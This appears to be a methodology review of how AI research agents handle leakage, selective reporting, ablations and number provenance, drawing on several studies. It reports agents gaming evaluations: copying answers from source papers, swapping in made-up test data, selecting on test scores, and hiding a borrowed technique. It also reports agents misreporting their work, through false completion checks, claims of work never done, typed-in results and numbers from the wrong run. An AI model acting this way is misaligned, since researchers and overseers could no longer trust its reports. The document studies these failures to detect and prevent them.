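In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) tested two open-source systems, Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, for four kinds of bad practice. Both systems carry a project from idea to finished paper. The researchers invented a task so that no language model would have seen it before. The systems had to classify strings of coloured shapes according to a hidden rule, such as "exactly three triangles, and the fourth symbol is red".

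*Choice of benchmark.* Luo and colleagues made 20 datasets of increasing difficulty, gave them meaningless names and listed them in random order with the best previous score on each. Each AI system had to choose four. Agent Laboratory took the first four on the list in 82.4% of the 945 runs in which it made a choice. The AI Scientist v2 took 47.1% of its choices from the easiest of five difficulty levels, compared with 18.0% when the researchers hid the previous scores. A method's accuracy looks high on easy datasets, although the best previous score is also higher.

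*Leakage.* This trap flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, to catch systems that looked at them. Even a method that has learned the rule perfectly will then score only about 80% or 70%, so a much higher score means something has gone wrong with the test. Neither system looked at the test labels in any of its 20 runs. But six of the 40 scores were above the ceiling, and four of those were 97% or higher. In these runs the systems had replaced the test data with a smaller sample or with data they had made up, and the papers did not always disclose it.

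*Choice of measure.* The systems could report either of two equally reasonable accuracy measures, one giving more weight to strings with many different shapes and the other to strings with many colours. Luo and colleagues altered the test labels so that one measure came out lower. A system selecting favourable results would tend to report the higher one. Agent Laboratory mostly followed the order of the instructions. When they listed the shape measure first, it reported only that measure in all 20 runs, including the ten in which it was the lower of the two. When they listed the colour measure first, it usually reported both. The AI Scientist v2 reported neither measure in 16 of its 40 runs, but used something else, such as its training loss. These choices were careless, but they show little sign that the systems were trying to make their results look better.

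*Selective reporting.* Both systems use a language model to choose which of several experiments to take further. Luo and colleagues gave the model five candidates, ranked from 1 to 5 by their training and validation scores. In the normal condition, the test scores followed the same order. In the other condition, they reversed the order of the test scores, so the lowest-ranked candidate had the best one. Each figure below comes from 200 trials.

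| Rank in training and validation | Agent Laboratory, normal | Agent Laboratory, reversed | AI Scientist v2, normal | AI Scientist v2, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | 78.5% | 43.5% | 82.0% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 8.0% | 20.5% | 8.0% | 1.0% |
| 3 | 9.5% | 11.0% | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 15.0% | 2.5% | 15.0% |
| 5 (worst) | 1.0% | 10.0% | 0.0% | 49.0% |

A system that ignored the test scores would have made similar choices in both conditions, but the AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing the worst candidate to choosing it about half the time. Validation and test scores seldom conflict so sharply in real projects, and picking the best of five candidates by test score adds only about 1.2 standard deviations of false gain. But these systems make such picks repeatedly during a project, and the false gain grows each time.

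This is the most serious of the four results because the fault is in the design. The systems' developers let the test scores reach the part that makes the selection, so the systems could select on the test data without breaking any rule. A developer could fix this by hiding those scores until the end.

Both systems are old, and The AI Scientist v2 wrote its code with o3-mini in these tests, but Epoch's results show that much stronger models still report selectively. Newer evidence on leakage is more mixed, and the results depend largely on whether there is an answer for the agent to find.

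### How test answers leak

Leakage was common in science long before research agents existed. In 2023 Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published a survey that traced it through 294 papers in 17 fields, an earlier stage of the count that has since reached about 650. They described eight types, which fall into three groups. In the hospital example, these would be:

- *The training and test data are not separate.* There may be no test set at all, or the same patient may appear on both sides. Researchers may also have used the test patients when filling in missing values or deciding which columns of the records to keep.
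- *An input gives away the answer.* One column might record a drug that doctors prescribe only to patients who have already come back.
- *The test does not match the claim.* A model might train on records from 2025 and "predict" returns in 2023. The test patients might be relatives of the training patients, or an unusual group that is easy to predict.

Choosing columns before setting test patients aside is an easy mistake to make because it seems harmless. In a dataset of 50 patients and 5,000 columns of random numbers, the 100 columns that best match the outcome will each have a correlation with it of about a third or more, by chance. If a researcher picks those columns first and only then sets some patients aside for testing, the columns will appear to predict the outcome in the test patients too, because those patients' outcomes were used to choose the columns. A researcher who sets the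 patients aside first will correctly find that the columns predict no better than guessing.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) recounts that the apparent advantage of complex models over classical baselines collapsed once Kapoor and Narayanan corrected for leakage in their survey. Their detailed example was predicting civil wars, where several studies had reported that complex models beat logistic regression. A complex model is better at exploiting a leak, so leakage can make it appear clearly better than a baseline when the two actually perform equally well.

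Research agents can also search for the answers. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) audited records of agents' work on 15 benchmarks for shortcuts, meaning ways to pass without the intended skill. It confirmed shortcuts in 331 of 494 records (67%) on the Frontier Science benchmark. In most of these, the agent had found the paper that the question came from and copied its solution. Both GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did this. The rate was also 67% on AutoLab (24 of 36 records), but it was below 22% on the other 13 benchmarks, and the audit found no shortcuts on five of them.

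Some leaks give an agent the answers without any search. Fei and colleagues describe a run in which the agent copied an answer key from a README file, the note that explains a folder's contents, and never opened the training data. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents wrote software to identify passages in recordings of Quran recitation. After each attempt, they received a report of the cases their software got wrong, which at first included the correct answers. An agent could have raised its score by building those answers into its program.

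A language model's training data may also have included the test questions. Ding and colleagues cite GSM1k, a newly written equivalent of a popular school mathematics test, on which some models' accuracy was up to 8% lower than on the original. Auditors can probe a model for signs that it has memorised a test, but these probes are unreliable.

*Beyond fabrication* re-analysed 540 judgments of agents that wrote follow-up papers on unsolved research questions, which have no answer to leak. The criteria for test-set leakage and hard-coded results almost never applied, and the agents more often failed by reporting real numbers from the wrong run. A low rate of leakage on such tasks does not mean that the same agents would not use an answer key if they found one.

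### Shortcut baselines

Searching the code for leaks finds only those the reader recognises. A *shortcut baseline* can reveal a leak that nobody has spotted. The researcher trains a model on information that should be useless for the task and checks whether the model does better than chance. If it does, either the data contain a flaw or the information was useful after all.

*Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* cites a 2026 study in which Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned models to answer questions about chest X-rays without giving them the X-rays. The models achieved top scores on the benchmarks, so a high score on those benchmarks is poor evidence that a model can read an X-ray. Nobody knows exactly how the models did it, but they probably inferred the answers from the wording of the questions. For instance, people might ask which side a fracture is on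 mainly when there is a fracture.

For the hospital test, a researcher might use only the record number, or only the length of the doctor's notes. Suppose half the patients return and a model that sees only the record number is right for 70% of them. Perhaps a clerk entered the returning patients in a separate batch. The agent's full model may or may not be relying on this, and subtracting 70 from 84 doesn't settle the matter. It is more useful to split the test patients into those the shortcut gets right and those it gets wrong:

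| How the full model might reach 84% | Accuracy where the shortcut is right | Accuracy where the shortcut is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It ignores the shortcut | 84% | 84% |
| It relies heavily on the shortcut | 99% | 50% |

The patients in the second group may be harder to predict, so a gap between the two groups is not proof. The best response is to correct the data and run the test again. Smith and colleagues did this when they found that question marks separated their harmless requests from their harmful ones.

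A related check is to shuffle the outcomes. The researcher randomly reassigns "returned" and "did not return" among all the patients, then repeats the entire analysis, including the choice of columns. Nothing in the records can now predict the outcome, so a result well above 50% must come from the procedure. This would catch the mistake with the 5,000 random columns, but not the drug that doctors prescribe only to returning patients, because shuffling breaks that connection too. A model trained on the drug column alone would reveal that problem.

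A shortcut baseline tests only the shortcuts that somebody thought to try, so the data may still contain others even if the baseline does no better than chance. If it does beat chance, the reason matters. A hospital's name might predict which patients return because of a fault in the records, or because some hospitals treat sicker patients. In the second case a model may reasonably use the name, although the model will probably do worse at a new hospital.

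### Several seeds

A researcher who trains both methods several times with different seeds can estimate the *noise floor*, the size of difference that chance alone produces between runs of the same method. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference d at the usual 5% significance level, each method needs about

16 × (σ / d)²

runs. With a noise of one point, that means 16 runs of each method to detect a difference of one point and 64 to detect half a point. Research agents often claim gains of this size from a single run.

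*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) re-evaluated recent methods for improving language models' reasoning, testing them all under the same conditions. Reinforcement learning gave little or no statistically significant gain on models that had already learned from a stronger model's answers. One such method, OpenRS, had looked promising in its original report but did not hold up over repeated evaluations. Reinforcement learning did help some models without this earlier training. Reasoning tests can be very short, which makes single results especially unreliable. On a test of 30 problems, the score of a model that solves half of them has a standard error of about 9 percentage points.

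The number of runs needed also depends on their purpose. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) measured how much coding agents' results vary when they repeat a task. A few attempts are enough for someone who wants one good program and checks first that it follows the rules. Finding out which agent or model is better takes tens of runs.

The average over repeated trials has to include every run. Sol and Fable 5 also trained the same method many times, but they kept the best results. New seeds cannot correct for test patients who happen to favor the method, because every run is tested on the same patients. They also cannot reveal leakage, which raises the score in every run and so makes a false result look stable.

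### A declared number of trials

If an agent reports how many variants it tried, readers can adjust for the selection effect themselves. Suppose the noise in a score has a standard deviation of one point. A single variant that makes no real difference then has a 5% chance of appearing to gain more than 1.6 points. For the best of 150 such variants, if they are independent, the 5% threshold rises to 3.4 points. A reported gain of 2.5 points is therefore fairly convincing if the agent tried one variant, but unremarkable if it tried 150.

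It isn't always clear what to count. Near-identical variants have correlated errors, so 150 of them produce less false gain than 150 different ones. An agent that builds on its earlier scores can produce more false gain, as the majority vote did. The count should also include the attempts of other agents in the same fleet. If ten agents try 15 variants each and the team reports only the best result, the winning agent's accurate count of 15 trials is only a tenth of the total.

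The agent may also leave the number out, as Sol did, so someone has to check the logs. Luo and colleagues tested whether a language model could do this. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash 200 projects, half of which involved selective reporting of results. With only the papers, it detected 32% of the selective projects and wrongly flagged 25% of the others. When it could also read the logs and code, it detected 67% and wrongly flagged 27%. Newer models may do better.

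### A sealed test

The most direct remedy is to keep some data away from the agent and use them once, after it has chosen its final method. In the second study in *Autoresearch with Coding Agents*, the experimenters split the examples once, into 151 for the agents to work with and 107 for the final test, with no recording appearing in both sets. They removed the correct answers from the failure reports. They told the agents that a held-out set existed and that memorising the other examples would not help, then scored the finished programs themselves. They had also written down their hypotheses before the runs, so they could not choose a convenient one afterwards.

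The result also shows how far the agent fitted its method to the validation data. *FML-bench* (2026) calculates this as

gap = improvement on validation data − improvement on test data

A positive gap is a sign of overfitting. A single gap includes the noise in both scores, so the average gap over many tasks is more informative.

A sealed test removes the selection effect but not the chance error. If the noise is one point, a single use of the test cannot confirm a gain of half a point. If the method fails and the agent revises it, the revised method is no longer fully independent of the test data. A few extra uses do limited damage if the agent doesn't learn the scores in between, because with this much noise the best of ten worthless variants gains about 1.5 points by chance. An organiser who must give feedback can reduce the damage by rounding the scores, or by reporting a new score only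 when it clearly beats the previous best.

Telling an agent that it will be judged on a hidden test set does not reliably change how it searches. One programmer asked Claude Fable to redraw images as polygons and told it that only its score on a hidden test set counted. Its last 13 submissions still used the same algorithm with different seeds to raise the validation score. The final test still gives a valid result in such a case, but the agent has wasted most of its attempts.

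Sealed data from the same source can also share the same flaws. If a clerk entered all the returning patients in a separate batch, the record numbers will reveal who returned in the sealed records too. Data from another hospital or a later year make a harder test. *Identical Runs, Different Results* scored programs on a later year than the one used to develop them, and measured how much the first year's scores had overstated each gain. Part of any drop in scores on a later year, though, may come from changes in the world rather than from selection.

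A held-out test can also stop being valid when newer models have seen the answer in training. Epoch's evaluation depended on models never having seen SDPO, but GPT-6 Astra's training data probably included the paper. Astra got the highest score with a method based on a partial copy of SDPO. Its write-up did not mention the technique, although Astra had searched the starting code for SDPO's name. To test whether such a model can invent a technique, Epoch would need one published after the model's training data ended.

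## Ablations and claims about why a method works

A gain that holds up on a sealed test is probably real, but the explanation for it may still be wrong. Suppose the agent in the hospital example added a component that reads doctors' notes. The agent reports that the method improved because the notes reveal which patients live alone. Without the component, accuracy falls from 84% to 79%. But the component may only be using the length of the notes, since doctors write more about sicker patients. This kind of ablation shows that the method needs the component in this setting, but not whether the component works for the stated reason.

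### How to run an ablation

If f(C) is the score of a method with its full set of components C, the effect of component i is

Δ_i = f(C) − f(C without i)

A trustworthy value takes some care:

1. *List the components.* The list should include things that a report treats as housekeeping, such as data cleaning or longer training. The sensible default settings that made a language model look good at tuning were a component of this kind.
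2. *Remove one at a time.* If removing a part also makes the model smaller, put an inert part of the same size in its place. Otherwise the ablation tests size as well.
3. *Retune.* The agent chose its settings with the part present, and they may not suit the reduced method. Without retuning, some of the drop comes from bad settings.
4. *Repeat over seeds.* As in any comparison, a one-point effect can take 16 runs of each version to detect. Single-run ablations, a weakness of Anthropic's August study of automated alignment researchers, cannot support claims about effects that small.
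5. *Test pairs.* Two parts may do the same job, so that each hides the loss of the other.

Agents and people often skip the last step because it takes many runs. A method with ten components has 10 single removals, 45 pairs, and 1,024 possible combinations. Measuring how two components interact also takes about twice as many runs of each version as measuring one component's effect with the same precision, because the calculation combines four noisy averages instead of two.

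### Parts that cover for each other

Suppose the hospital method also uses the number of a patient's previous admissions (A) and the number of drugs the patient takes (B). Both reflect how ill the patient is.

| Version | Accuracy | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 84.0% | – |
| Without A | 83.8% | 0.2 points |
| Without B | 83.7% | 0.3 points |
| Without either | 78.0% | 6.0 points |

If parts A and B can each make up for the loss of the other, an agent that removes one at a time would report that neither matters, and someone might then delete both and lose six points. If A and B instead work only in combination, removing either one loses all six points, and adding the two losses gives a total of twelve.

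Many papers start from a plain method and add parts one by one, so the credit each part gets depends on the order. Here, adding A first credits A with 5.7 points and B with 0.3, while adding B first credits B with 5.8 and A with 0.2.

*Act As a Real Researcher* (Wang, Lv and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice problems like these. In one of its 82 tasks, a draft paper describes a method with three components and reports results for six of the eight possible combinations. With the third component switched off, accuracy is 60.1% with neither A nor B, 78.0% with A alone and 90.2% with both. The draft concludes that A is the most important component, but both missing combinations include B without A, so B alone might do just as well. The agent has to notice the missing combinations and judge whether they were left out selectively.

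In a June 2026 test of 20 combinations of model and agent software, 80% of runs solved a task on discovering an interaction, but only 45% solved one on detecting an inflated baseline. The best combination, which used Claude Opus 4.7, solved 68.3% of all the tasks.

### Whether agents can plan and run ablations

Planning an ablation means deciding which parts of a method might matter. *AbGen* (2025), an early test, had language models design an ablation for a part that researchers had already picked. *AblationBench* (Abramovich and Chechik, 2025) left that choice to the model. In one task, a model reads a paper up to the end of its method section and proposes five ablations, which a panel of LLM judges compares with those the paper's authors ran. In the other, it reads a full conference submission and proposes two missing ablations, which the judges compare with those the reviewers requested.

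The benchmark dates from July 2025, but its current version includes newer models. The best of them, GPT-5.4, found 45% of the target ablations on average, with an F1 score of 0.35. On a small set of papers in the first task, ten doctoral students scored 0.66 and GPT-5.4 scored 0.43. The models were better at proposing parts to remove than at proposing sensible replacements, and they often suggested changing a setting instead. Running a model as an agent, with tools and many steps, worked no better than a single prompt.

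A model could lose points on this benchmark for proposing a good ablation that isn't in the original paper. Abramovich and Chechik checked 105 of GPT-5.4's proposals and found that 58 matched ablations in the papers and only 7 of the others were valuable, so such proposals account for little of the shortfall. Stronger models have since appeared and may well score higher.

Agents seem to be better at running ablations. *AblateCell* (Xia, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that reproduces a published model and then removes its parts. The team tested it in April 2026 on three models that predict the effects of gene perturbations, including GEARS and CPA. The agent completed 88.9% of the work from start to finish without help, compared with 59.0% for six human experts, who had only two hours per task. It also identified 93.3% of the components that experts considered most important.

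Xia and colleagues also ablated their own agent, which normally spends more of its runs on the kinds of change that have had large effects so far. When they made it choose changes at random, it completed almost as much of the work (88.1%), but its success at identifying important components fell to 53.3%. Someone who measured only completed work would have concluded that the agent's way of choosing made little difference.

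Their interpretation of GEARS goes further than the ablation supports. GEARS shares information between perturbed genes with related functions. Removing that step raised its mean squared error by 89.7%, and they concluded that the step is "essential for capturing complex interactions between genetic perturbations". But Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues had found that GEARS predicts interactions no better than a baseline that assumes no change. The step can reduce the error without capturing any interactions. A direct test would measure how well GEARS predicts interactions alone, with and without the step.

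### Right results with wrong explanations

Eulig (2026), in *Position: Correct Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, a paper at a workshop of the machine learning conference ICML, studied agents whose results looked right but whose explanations were false. Each agent had a simulation of a light detector in ice and had to find out whether the arrival times of photons could distinguish two kinds of particle, muons and electrons. One measure that physicists know to work is

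f_early = photons arriving within about 1 nanosecond of the first / all photons detected

When the particle passes 10 metres from the detector, this averages about 0.37 for muons and 0.17 for electrons.

Claude Opus 4.6 made 20 of the 28 attempts, five with each of four prompts:

| Prompt | Right-looking result, wrong explanation |
|---|---|
| The research question only | 3 of 5 |
| The question and a five-step procedure for checking the work | 0 of 5 |
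| The formula for f_early and the physics behind it | 0 of 5 |
| Background information that included a false claim | 1 of 5 |

None of the five agents given only the question chose f_early, but all five that received the formula used it correctly. Two Gemini 2.5 models made the other eight attempts, and three of those had the same fault. The abstract on the conference's website gives the number as four, but the full paper excludes one because the agent's result was also wrong. The Gemini models gave wrong explanations both times they used the five-step procedure.

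The three failures in the first row came from the same mistake. The agents counted photons in the first 20% to 25% of each event's duration instead of the first nanosecond. At 10 metres, the share of photons in this window was 0.92 for electrons and 0.69 for muons, and the agents explained that electrons produce a sharper initial burst of light. Muons actually produce the sharper burst. Electron events contained about eight times as many photons, so they were more likely to include a few very late ones, which lengthen the event and therefore the window. If most photons arrive within 10 nanoseconds and the last arrives at 20, the first quarter of the event lasts 5 nanoseconds and misses many of them. If the last arrives at 100, the first quarter lasts 25 nanoseconds and includes nearly all of them. At 25 metres, where both particles produced about four photons per event, the difference disappeared.

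An ablation would not have exposed this mistake, because the agents' measure did separate the particles at 10 metres. The agents had also admitted that it worked only at short range, but they were wrong about why it worked.

Eulig therefore proposes separate scores for the outcome, the mechanism and honesty (stating limits and changing one's mind when the data require it). The last prompt in the table shows why a single score is not enough. All five agents rejected the false claim after looking at their data. One then chose a different measure, the spread of arrival times, and claimed that the geometry of a muon's track spreads its light over 10 to 15 nanoseconds. That agent's own table gave 6.73 nanoseconds at 10 metres, hardly more than the 6.52 for electrons.

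Eulig proposes checking a mechanism by using the explanation to predict what happens under conditions that the agent did not use to support it, then testing the prediction. For example, if muon light has a wide spread because of geometry, the spread should be clearly wider for muons at every distance. This check caught four of the seven wrong explanations. Catching the other three required calculating f_early from the agents' data, which is possible only if somebody already knows the right measure. Both checks can refute an explanation but cannot confirm one. Eulig also devised them after classifying the runs, so catching all seven does not show how well they would work on new cases. The study shows that the problem exists but not how common it is, because it used one simulation and few attempts, and only one person classified the runs.

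Newer models have a similar weakness. *EurekaBench* (Geng, Wu et al., October 2026) tested agents on 26 problems from six sciences and scored both their predictions and the scientific insights that followed from their proposed mechanisms. GPT-6 Astra scored 47.4% on prediction and 29.4% on insights, while human scientists' published solutions scored 48.8% and 69.7%. Claude Fable 5.1 had the same prediction score as Astra but scored 42.4% on insights. The comparison with humans favours them somewhat, because many of the insight questions came from their own published findings and each agent had only four hours. But that doesn't explain why two agents with equal prediction scores differed by 13 points on insights. Accurate predictions are therefore a poor guide to whether an agent has understood the mechanism.

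Agents sometimes get the whole answer right. In *How AI Agents Discover Scientific Equations* (2026), a team of agents rediscovered a known formula for how strongly five water waves interact, given their frequencies, with no error on 250 held-out points. Standard equation-fitting and machine learning methods had more data but never reached zero error.

A correct mechanism should also be useful elsewhere. *Unsatz* (2026) tests this by asking agents to work out the rules of one simulated world and then giving them a related one. Agents that had a correct program for the first world solved the related one in 15 of 42 attempts, compared with 5 of 64 for agents without one. In a control world, a correct program made almost no difference (2 of 42 against 1 of 64), so the benefit seems to come from the mechanism rather than from having a working program to copy.

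### Agents that ignored their own evidence

An ablation is useful only if the agent takes the result into account. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reported that AI agents doing chemistry research often ignore results. Its figures come from *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues, April 2026), which covers eight kinds of task, such as identifying the metals dissolved in a solution, operating a microscope and working out a hidden electrical circuit.

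| What happened | Share of runs |
|---|---|
| The agent gathered evidence and went on without using it | 68% |
| It stated a hypothesis and never tested it | 53% |
| It changed its mind because evidence contradicted it | 26% |
| It tested one hypothesis in several independent ways | 7% |

The paper describes more than 25,000 runs, but these percentages come from a much smaller sample, 619 runs according to Science News. The 26% is a share of all the runs in that sample, some of which may have produced no contradictory evidence. The news report presents it as how often agents successfully used contradictory evidence, but the success rate among runs that produced such evidence could be higher.

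Agents ignored evidence more often in routine tasks (82% of runs) than in tasks that required forming and testing hypotheses (60%), yet they did best on the routine ones. When the steps are known in advance, an agent can often finish correctly without thinking about intermediate results. Scoring only the final answer would therefore not reveal that an agent ignores evidence until it faced a problem where doing so affected the answer.

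Ríos-García and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to label the steps in each run, and its labels agreed closely with those of human experts on a sample of 25. The agents ran on GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which are now old, so the exact rates are out of date. But Fei and colleagues found similar behaviour in newer models, which noted serious flaws in their own work and left their conclusions unchanged. One precaution is to have the agent write down, before it runs an ablation, which result would make it abandon its explanation.

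### Removing the information a method is said to use

The strongest ablation for a claimed mechanism leaves the method intact and removes the information that the method supposedly exploits. If the score holds, the explanation is wrong. For the claim that doctors' notes help by revealing who lives alone, the results might look like this:

| Version | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 84% |
| Without the component that reads notes | 79% |
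| With every mention of living arrangements deleted from the notes | 84% |
| With each patient's notes exchanged for another patient's notes of the same length | 84% |

The second row seems to support the agent, but the third contradicts its explanation. The last row suggests that the component uses the length of the notes, because that is the only property of a patient's own notes that the exchange preserves.

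Whether to retrain the model after removing the information depends on what the researcher wants to learn. If the existing model scores just as well on the edited notes, it was not relying on the deleted information. If it scores worse, the cause may only be that the edited notes differ from its training data. Retraining on edited notes removes that problem, but the model can then learn to use other information instead. If the retrained model still reaches 84%, the information is unnecessary for that score, although the original model may have used it. Running both tests takes little more work than running one.

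Deleting a phrase may also fail to remove the information, since notes that no longer say "lives alone" may still mention a daughter who visits every day. To check, a researcher can train a separate model to predict from the edited notes who lives alone. If it succeeds, the information is still there, and an unchanged score doesn't show whether the original model relies on it. If the original model's accuracy falls after the deletion, the researcher can delete the same amount of unrelated text to see how much of the fall comes from damage to the notes.

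The random-weight controls in interpretability follow the same logic, since they remove everything a network has learned. For GEARS, a researcher could keep the step that shares information between genes but connect the genes at random. If the error stayed low after retraining, the step's benefit could not come from knowledge of what the genes do.

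## Tracing reported numbers and repeating experiments

Baselines, sealed tests and ablations all take for granted that the numbers in a report came from the experiments it describes. With AI research agents, that needs checking too. A reader who sees the hospital agent's 84% can ask three questions about it, and each usually costs more to answer than the one before:

| Question | How to answer it | What can still be wrong after a "yes" |
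|---|---|---|
| Did this run produce this number? | Find the number in the run's own records | The run was faulty or lucky |
| Does the code produce it again? | Run the same code on the same data | The test leaks, the baseline is weak, or someone typed the result into the code |
| Does the claim hold in a new implementation? | Write the method again from its description | Both implementations share a mistake |

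The first question is about a number's *provenance*, the record of which run, metric and data produced it.

### An integrity check that most papers failed

For *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) asked ten scientists, most connected with US national laboratories, to propose follow-ups to their own papers. This gave 15 open problems in fields such as quantum computing and plasma physics. Nine agents attempted every problem with no time limit and submitted a paper, code and logs for each one. An LLM judge, GPT-6 Astra, checked the 135 submissions against conditions that the scientists had set and the agents had seen in advance.

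No submission met all the conditions. Only 21 passed the integrity part of the check (11 by GPT-6 Astra, 6 by GPT-5.6 Sol and 4 by Claude Opus 5.5). A single failed item failed a submission, but requiring only 90% of the items would have raised the number that passed to just 31. Among the 114 failures, the most common faults were a paper that did not match its code (90 submissions), numbers that contradicted the logs (85) and claims of work the agent had never done (68).

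Lee and colleagues also read the records of 64 attempts. In 58 of them, the agent had approved its own work after weak checks. In one, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants at two sizes each, but left one of the sizes out of the launch script. It then used the list of runs in that script to check for completion, so the check reported 41 of 41 runs finished, although four planned runs had never started.

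### Real numbers from the wrong experiment

A failed integrity check does not show whether an agent invented its numbers or misreported real ones. To find out, *Beyond fabrication* labelled 256 numbers by hand, from 18 of the same submissions. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors, and 158 matched the right result. Of the remaining 53, which were unsupported, 47 were misattributed, meaning that they appeared in the agent's files only as something else, such as the result of a different experiment, metric or run. The other 6 did not appear at all. After a correction for how the sample was drawn, misattributed numbers make up 81% of the unsupported ones.

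In one paper, the number reported as the new method's error was the standard deviation from a different experiment. In another, the score reported for the new method belonged to the baseline. A third reported the result of one seed as the average of three. Some of the six missing numbers came from earlier literature, and the agents seem to have calculated others while writing without saving them, so even the missing numbers don't prove that the agents made up results.

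A null model shows a weakness in the four-in-five figure. The agents' files contain so many numbers that almost any value will turn up somewhere. When the researchers raised each reported number by seven units in its last decimal place, making it certainly wrong, 88% of the altered numbers still matched something in the files. So if the agents had invented all 53 unsupported numbers, most would have matched something too, and could have received the same label. One paper's figure of 1.57 for extra quantum operations matched only the recorded duration of a step, 1.57 seconds.

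The better evidence for misattribution is that many of the matches are plausible reporting errors. A baseline's score printed as the new method's is unlikely to be a coincidence. The researchers say that few matches were with unrelated lines, so misattribution is probably the main problem, but they give no count, so its exact share is uncertain.

### How the provenance checker works

The same researchers wrote a program that looks for the source of each number without using a language model. It works in five steps:

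1. *Collect the claims.* The program extracts every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent. It also takes the surrounding 160 characters or, in a table, the row label, column header and caption.
2. *Collect the evidence.* It lists the numbers in result files and logs, with their labels. It ignores the agent's notes and the paper itself, because a number there does not show that an experiment produced it.
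3. *Match the values.* A logged number matches if it rounds to the reported one.
4. *Compare the contexts.* The program scores each match by how many words the two contexts share.
5. *Try decoys.* It repeats the search for ten slightly different values.

The score in the fourth step is

score = |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|)

where C is the set of words around the claim and E is the set of words in the logged number's label and file path. Suppose the hospital paper reports 84.2% in a passage with 16 different words. One logged 84.2% has a five-word label that shares four words with the passage. Together they contain 17 different words, so the score is 4 / (√17 × √16) = 0.24. Another logged 84.2% has a three-word label that shares only "accuracy", and it scores 1 / (√18 × √16) = 0.06. The threshold is 0.12, so only the first can count as the source.

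The decoys for 84.2% run from 83.2% to 85.2% in steps of 0.2 percentage points. The program certifies 84.2% only if it scores higher than every decoy. If the files contain hundreds of similar accuracies with similar labels, some decoy will score just as well, so finding a match for 84.2% means little.

The researchers' ablation shows that the last two steps prevent different errors. Comparing contexts raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoys did not raise that share further, but it reduced the share of deliberately wrong values that the program accepted from 18.9% to 1.3%. Someone who judged the decoys only by the hand-labelled numbers would have removed the main protection against invented numbers.

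The program certified 85 of the 211 labelled results, and 78 of those 85 (92%) were traceable. The sample was chosen to include many certified results. The program certifies only about 23% of all results in the papers.

Of the 126 labelled results the program left uncertified, 80 were traceable, so treating "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong most of the time. The program missed some of these because the sentence reported several results, so the words it shared with the correct log line made up less of it. It missed others because a vaguely labelled log line scored higher than the true source. It is sensible to accept certified numbers as correctly reported and have a person check the rest.

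### Language models as auditors

The researchers gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same guide and extracts as the human annotators. It recognised 95% of the traceable numbers, about twice as many as the program, but it made the more serious mistake of accepting unsupported numbers more often, accepting 19 of the 53 compared with 7 for the program. The two work well together. On results not used for tuning, 51 of the 52 numbers that both accepted were traceable.

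The researchers also had Claude Opus 5.5 repeat the integrity check that GPT-6 Astra, the official judge, had run on 30 whole submissions. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 12 and GPT-6 Astra passed 6, and they gave the same verdict on 22. Each judge was highly consistent when it graded a submission again, so repeating either one would not have revealed how much the pass rate depends on the choice of judge. Both found the fewest faults in OpenAI's agents, so GPT-6 Astra's favourable verdicts on them were not only due to bias towards its own work. Claude Opus 5.5 was especially lenient with Anthropic's agents, but that could be chance in a sample this small. No human expert settled the disagreements, so it is unclear which judge was more accurate.

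Judges also look at few numbers, with only about 2.4 items per submission in the official check on whether numbers could be traced. Claude Opus 5.5, as an agent, did well on these items, yet the program certified only 14% of the numbers in its papers, compared with 76% for GPT-6 Astra and 63% for GPT-5.6 Sol, possibly because its headline numbers were more reliable than the other numbers in its papers.

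### Requiring evidence before accepting a claim

Another approach is to make the agent's software reject any claim without evidence. *Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) tested this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet on eight short tasks, such as training an image model. With only instructions to reflect on and criticise its work, the agent claimed success on all eight tasks, but none of the claims had a record to support it.

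EviBound adds two checks. Before a run, the agent must specify the record, files and measurements that would show success, and the software rejects placeholders such as "to be generated". After the run, the software checks the experiment log to see whether the run finished and left the promised files. With both checks, seven of the eight tasks passed and the software blocked the other. The checks added about 8% to the running time.

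The improvement from zero to seven is less impressive than it sounds. The first version did not have to log its work, so the agent may have done a task even if there is no record of it. Chen also ran each version only once. In a version with only the second check, five or six tasks passed, depending on which of the paper's tables is right. The paper counts two other tasks as false claims, although the check had caught both. The check before the run therefore mainly avoided wasted work, and it blocked one task that had passed without it.

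EviBound mostly establishes that a run exists. Checking the measurements is optional, and any value within a declared range passes. An agent could complete a run, save all its files and still report a number from a different run.

### Running the code again

In *FABSCORE*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues used a coding agent to check 6,978 results in 144 AI-written papers. The agent read the code and logs first and ran the code only if reading was not enough. It verified half the results and could not check 28.8%. The remaining 21.2% were what the researchers call fabrications, a term that includes any mismatch between the paper and the code or its output, deliberate or not. AI reviewers had missed most of the fabrications they could have seen.

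In most of these mismatches, the code did not run the experiment the paper described. Nearly half of those cases involved simulated or typed-in values. One program was supposed to measure how often a system reached its goal, but set the success rate at 0.85 and added random noise. Anyone who reran it would get about 85% each time, with the small differences between runs that a real experiment would show. Many of the systems behind these papers are old. Lee and colleagues found typed-in results in only 2 of their 135 submissions.

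Rerunning the code also repeats a weak baseline. A rerun of the heating and cooling forecasts would train the same broken network and produce the same 22.4% advantage, and the paper, code and logs would all match. Even a new implementation can repeat the problem if it uses the paper's settings, as happened with AdamW's learning rate. To find the error, someone has to depart from the original procedure and tune the old method properly.

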